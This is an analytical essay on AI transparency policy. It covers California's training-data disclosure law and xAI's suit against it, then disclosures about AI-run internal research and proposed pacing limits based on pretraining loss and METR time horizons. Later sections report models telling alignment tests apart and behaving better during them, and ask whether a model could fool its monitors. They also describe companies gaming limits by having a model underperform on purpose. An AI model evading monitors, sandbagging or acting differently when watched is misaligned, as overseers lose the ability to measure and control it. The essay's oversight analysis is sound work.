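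Third, companies may respond in ways the law's supporters did not intend. After the United States required food companies to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient because companies risked less by declaring too much than too little. This left people with a sesame allergy with fewer choices. A developer can likewise protect itself by saying that its data "may include" almost anything. It could also list thousands of sources without showing which ones mattered, or relabel sensitive data instead of using less of it.

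### xAI's case against the law

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and now operates as SpaceXAI, sued California on 29 December 2025 to stop the state from enforcing AB 2013 against it. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argued that the law compels speech, takes the company's trade secrets without compensation and is too vague to follow. xAI had posted a limited summary as a precaution.

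The free-speech claim rests on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits the government's power both to silence people and to make them speak. Whether the claim succeeds depends largely on how closely judges examine the law.

| Level of review | What it requires | Who argues for it or applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | A compelling state interest and a rule tightly fitted to it | xAI |
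| Intermediate | A substantial interest that the rule directly advances, without going further than necessary | The trial judge, provisionally |
| Relaxed | Factual, uncontroversial information and no undue burden | California and its supporters |

xAI says strict review is right because the state dictates what the company must say and favours certain viewpoints. It points to the exemptions for security and aviation, and to the legislature's hope that disclosure would help identify biased data. In its view, California is trying to influence what models say by exposing what goes into them. Judge Jesus Bernal rejected this at an early stage. He saw nothing political about a customer who wants to know whether a model learned from certain medical data, and nothing in the law that would censor a model because of its data.

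xAI also argues that the information has no value to consumers, who care how well a model works. Test results would serve them better, it says, while its rivals have the expertise to exploit facts about its data. Guha and colleagues gave a similar reason for preferring performance figures, though not for abolishing data disclosure. Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the summaries. But he also said that evidence might later show them to be of limited use for important decisions, and that "consumer curiosity" alone is generally not a sufficient interest under intermediate review.

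The argument about decisions therefore has legal force. If the intermediate standard applies, California has to show that the summaries advance a substantial interest, and listing people who might merely like to read them will not be enough. On appeal, xAI said curiosity was the only interest the state had asserted in the trial court, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). California replies that the information helps people compare systems and judge where a model's biases or limits might come from.

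In Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), a group of scholars and campaign organisations named more specific readers, including artists who want to know whether developers pay for data, parents worried that a chatbot learned from datasets known to contain images of child abuse, and buyers in regulated industries worried about liability. The group compares the summary to an ingredient label. These are persuasive reasons for some disclosure, but they also show the specification gap. A parent can look up a dataset's history only if the developer names the dataset, and OpenAI's summary gives broad categories.

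The Knight Institute, which defends free speech, supports California too. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) says that transparency laws can inform people's decisions as citizens as well as consumers, and that courts should review accurate product disclosures under a relaxed standard. This would include people who value knowing about powerful technology but aren't buying anything.

The trade-secret claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. xAI treats the sources and size of its datasets, and how it cleans them, as property that loses its value once rivals know about it. xAI may have taken much of its data from public sources, but a clever choice of sources can still be worth protecting. Many developers would think to train a legal model on court websites, for example, but fewer might think to use a particular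 government archive.

California answers that the law requires only general descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. Judge Bernal likewise criticised the company for its "generalizations and hypotheticals", quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI also called the law too vague, saying it could not tell whether a summary should run to 100 words or 100 pages, but Bernal thought the list of topics made the duty clear enough for now.

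California can answer the trade-secret objection by stressing how general the summaries are, but that makes it harder to show that they help anyone. xAI has the opposite problem. The more it says the summaries would reveal, the harder it is to call them useless, although it can say that only rivals would benefit. Membership access would partly avoid this conflict, because telling the novelist whether her own book was in the training data would help her more than a list of sources and reveal much less to a competitor.

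Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026, though he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on free speech. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November, and one of its judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and developers must still comply with the law. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend enforcement against xAI while the case continues, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger the safety disclosures required by California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315.

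The court may allow some disclosure requirements and block others, as it did in a separate case about California's climate rules. It let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and financial risks from climate change, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

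### What a vague summary can still support

Defenders of modest rules can accept most of Shen and colleagues' criticism and still want to keep AB 2013, because a published statement gives people something to contradict. If a developer says it licensed all its datasets, a contractor who knows otherwise can report a specific falsehood. Where nobody can check a claim from outside, Shen and colleagues themselves expect regulators to depend on complaints from data workers, suppliers and copyright owners.

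A summary can also help someone decide whether a lawsuit is worth pursuing. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who learns where a dataset came from and when the developer collected it. Any drawing she first published after the collection ended cannot be in that dataset, but if she knows that the source contains her work, she has a stronger reason to see a lawyer. During a lawsuit, a court can order the developer to disclose much more than any summary contains. When authors sued OpenAI, a federal court allowed them to inspect training data.

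This benefit depends on disclosing dataset names and collection dates. A summary that mentions "publicly available data" collected since about 2018 rules out almost nothing, so it doesn't help an illustrator decide whether to sue. Requiring developers to name the public datasets they use, with a collection period for each, would help her more than adding another topic to the twelve on California's list. Developers could disclose the names of confidential suppliers only to a regulator.

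Weak rules can also lead to stronger ones. California's lawmakers can now see what companies publish without a prescribed format, and the EU's template gives them one they could copy. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, calls transparency "the floor for AI governance, not the ceiling". But the companies that objected to a full description would probably object to a stricter amendment, and lawmakers may feel they have already dealt with training data. A review date in the law would help, especially if the state had to report by then how many people had used a summary in a complaint or lawsuit.

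## AI-run AI research: disclosure meant to guide the pace of development

Lawmakers often decide what developers must disclose and leave others to find a use for it, as California did with training data. In autumn 2026, the leading AI companies instead started with the decision that disclosure would inform, which was how fast to develop AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for developers to slow AI progress together. His call left open how anyone would measure the pace, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) points out.

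Disclosure here is meant to inform the decision of whether and when to limit how fast AI capabilities grow. The decision is pressing because companies increasingly use AI to do AI research. If each model speeds up work on the next, capabilities could grow faster than people can check them. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that developers must avoid such "recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

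Outsiders can see little of this work, because a company can use a model for its own research long before release. Anthropic's staff, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of its development. Larkfield's engineers already use their new model every day. If they are using it to build its successor, the regulator could spend the six weeks before release studying a model that Larkfield is already replacing.

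### What companies could disclose about internal models

California's quarterly risk summaries and the EU code both cover internal use, but neither specifies which facts a company should report. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes questions to fill this gap. The questions cover any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can also use it. A definition limited to unreleased models would omit a public model that helps build its successor.

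The questions fall into four categories. The table gives one from each.

| Category | Question | Benefit of an answer | Risk | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How much of the computing for in-house use of AI goes to models doing sensitive work? | A sudden rise may mean that AI is taking over more of the research | Rivals learn the company's strategy and may speed up | Regulators or evaluators; a rough summary for the public |
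| Usage | What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how? | Shows how easily a model's mistake or sabotage could go unnoticed | It may reveal how the company builds models, and a low share would attract criticism | The public for the share; evaluators for the details |
| Safety mitigations | How has the company tested whether a model can fool its monitors? | Experts can point out weaknesses | Attackers, or the model itself, could learn how to evade the monitors | Evaluators and regulators; a redacted account for the public |
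| Governance | What worrying behaviour does the company look for, and how will it respond? | People can later compare the response with the plan | Fear of having to publish bad news may discourage the company from looking | The public, with sensitive details for regulators |

The last column follows Charnock and colleagues' general advice to give summaries to the public and sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. For now, they would let each company decide which details are sensitive, so a company could label an embarrassing fact as sensitive.

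They would start with four questions. Two are the usage and governance questions above, and the other two cover what precautions are in place and how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones. They chose these partly because companies can answer them easily, but ease is a poor guide to what a decision about pace requires. The four leave out the question about computing, though answers to it over time would show whether a company was handing more of its research to AI.

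Charnock and colleagues want a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's internal use changes significantly. They prefer this to adding a chapter to system cards, which appear only when a company releases a model and could leave out research that never leads to a product.

They acknowledge that outsiders would find the reports hard to verify, but think companies have little reason to mislead because a written record could later be used against them. This seems optimistic, since the record helps only if somebody eventually learns the truth, and a company that wants to avoid a limit on its research has a strong reason to understate how much of that research AI does. Giving outsiders access is a better safeguard, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have all let METR test their most capable internal models.

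Voluntary reports also leave out companies that choose not to write them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a mandatory version in October 2026. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the group's framework would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models and give the federal government a closer look at this work. It makes sense to inform federal officials because a federal limit could cover every American developer. But they would need the legal power to impose one, which the draft SAFE AI Act would give them by allowing limits on how fast capabilities grow.

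### Pretraining loss and perplexity

The companies' own debate has centred on a single number, the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To test it, researchers give it text that it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that came next. They calculate the loss by taking the natural logarithm of each probability, reversing the sign and averaging the results. Perplexity is *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power of the loss. For both measures, lower values mean better predictions.

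Suppose the test text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

loss = (0.693 + 1.386 + 2.079) / 3 = 1.386

perplexity = e^1.386 = 4

On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 0.693 and a perplexity of 2.

Companies divide text into tokens differently, which makes their figures for loss per token hard to compare. Suppose one model treats "unlock" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, for a loss of 1.386. Another splits the word into "un" and "lock" and gives each part a probability of 1/2. Both give the whole word the same probability, but the second model's loss per token is only 0.693. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* found that such differences could change perplexity by up to 21.6%. Davidmanheim (2026),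 in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

### The exchange of November and December 2026

OpenAI had tracked its models' loss privately since at least 2019. On 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the figures for models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He accepted that this would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

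The test text is OpenAI's own code, which the company keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until people could understand and monitor AI better. One possible milestone for that progress is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

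Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the recent one. Companies that took a year to negotiate a limit at 0.70 could therefore pass it before they agreed.

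Whether the fast rate will last depends on its cause. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of ideas and spare computing power at once. In that case, the fall may slow once the company has caught up. If AI-run research is the cause, the fall may continue at the same rate or speed up. The loss figures are not enough to identify the cause, but answers to Charnock and colleagues' questions about usage could help.

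The data are also limited. They cover 13 models, and OpenAI admits that its test text is small, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Broader indices of capability do not show the same sudden change. To explain the discrepancy, METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

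On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's leaders, proposed that developers agree on successive limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that they suggested using Pachocki's measure for these limits. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that they also wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September at "a real competitive cost". They named no outside verifier or government overseer.

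Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. He valued loss as a research tool but argued that a limit based on it would miss much of what makes models capable and be easy to game. He added that such a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, and warned that this approach may be more dangerous.

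His figures support the first of these arguments. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that o3 scored 149 with roughly the same loss. Any limit on loss that allowed GPT-4o would therefore have allowed o3.

### What a limit on loss would achieve

OpenAI's longer record shows the same weakness. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were released almost three years apart but differed little in loss, and Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training. Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws built around pre-training could become outdated as companies found other ways to improve models.

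In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on loss. He measured the loss of 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and compared it with their scores on an index from the research group Epoch AI. Scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with equal loss, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best models with downloadable weights. About 52% of the progress therefore happened without any fall in loss, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a cap could at most halve the pace.

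Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over exactly, especially once a cap was in force. Companies that could no longer improve pre-training would put more money and staff into everything else, so the slowdown might well be smaller.

Ivanov's work also suggests that an outside body with access to the models could use the measure to compare them fairly. He corrected for differences in tokens and used text published after the models' training data ended, and his result barely changed whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text. The two companies' published curves are not comparable, as Kaplan says, because each uses its own private code, but a shared test could fix that.

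*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) warns that while a cap held back training runs, researchers could keep finding better methods and save them for later. If a company broke the agreement or a thief stole the methods, capabilities could jump. Larsen and colleagues also think that today's pre-trained models may already be good enough for later training to turn them into AI researchers better than any human.

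They still support a cap if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because even an imperfect standard would delay some progress and companies could improve it. This argument is persuasive if the cap is a first step, but the cap would not be worth having if lawmakers or the public took it as proof that the companies had the pace of development under control.

### Time horizons and the share of research that AI leads

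METR's time horizons include the gains that don't show up in loss, because METR tests finished models. It gives them tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, cites a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. That is how long the tasks would take a person, not how long the model works. It also doesn't mean that the model can work unsupervised for an afternoon, since it fails half the tasks of that length.

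*METR Time Horizons* reports that METR first estimated that models' time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. By November 2026, METR's estimate of the doubling time was 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year, according to its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

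Work that passes an automatic check may still be poor. METR's *Notes* describe a finding that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a common test. Time horizons are therefore better evidence of a trend than of how much research a model could take over. Horizons for public models may also understate what companies' internal models can do.

In a September 2026 post about measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Of the figures published so far, this one bears most directly on whether AI is starting to build its own successors.

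Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so an outsider would want to see how they distinguished leading a project from helping with one. The estimate also measures Claude's share of the work rather than the pace of research. If Anthropic's people did as much as before and Claude's 26% was all extra, total output would rise by only about 35%. METR's team inside the company estimated in October that AI had roughly doubled the pace of improvement, and Anthropic's staff had earlier reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from Claude Mythos Preview. These figures don't contradict each other, because they measure different things, but a limit set at "twofold" would have applied months earlier or later depending on which one the agreement used.

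### Who would act on each number

The table applies the decision test to the three measures.

| Measure | Who would act | At what value | With what power | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Developers that accept a common limit | Not agreed | A voluntary promise | Only with access to the model before release |
| METR's time horizon | No one in particular | Not agreed | None attached to the figure | Yes for public models; with access for internal ones |
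| Share of research led by Claude | Anthropic | Not agreed | Control over its own research | Only with access to records of the work |

Loss is the only one of the three with a proposed consequence and a group of companies meant to carry it out. But the limit would apply only to companies that signed, and they could leave. Altman has linked the idea to a White House accord in which AI companies agreed to establish safety standards, but that agreement does not commit them to a particular limit.

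The missing values are a bigger gap than they look, because developers or officials can't choose one without knowing roughly how dangerous a model is at a given loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A threshold of 0.70 would therefore be a precaution based on a guess. It may still be worth adopting, because an unnecessary pause would delay progress by some months, while the harm from a missed danger could be much harder to undo.

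Developers would also need a way to decide when to lift a limit. The three measures don't help with that because they don't show whether people can monitor a more capable model. Tests of monitoring would be more useful, but even these are becoming less reliable. METR reported in November that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish alignment tests, which check how a model behaves, from tests of ability. A model that recognises an alignment test may behave better during it than during real work.

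### How the numbers would change under a limit

Companies normally want their models to score well, but under a limit they would want some scores to look worse. Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a company training a model never to write the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, which would make its perplexity infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick at once. It would be harder to judge a company that changed how it divided text into tokens, or trained its model to predict several tokens at a time, because there can be honest reasons for both.

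The other measures have similar weaknesses. A company could make a model underperform on METR's tasks. To report a lower share of AI-led research, it could have an employee approve each of Claude's plans and call the projects human-led, even if the employee never rejected one. Past figures are more trustworthy than future ones would be because companies produced them before anything depended on the results.

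Auditors could catch some of this by reading the training code and data. They could also give a model extra training to bring out abilities that the company had hidden. Kaplan's proposal includes evaluators who work inside the companies. They could run a shared test on private text before a model goes into internal use, then announce only whether the model had crossed the limit. The public would know whether the company had kept its promise, and rivals would learn much less about how far ahead it was than they would from the exact loss.
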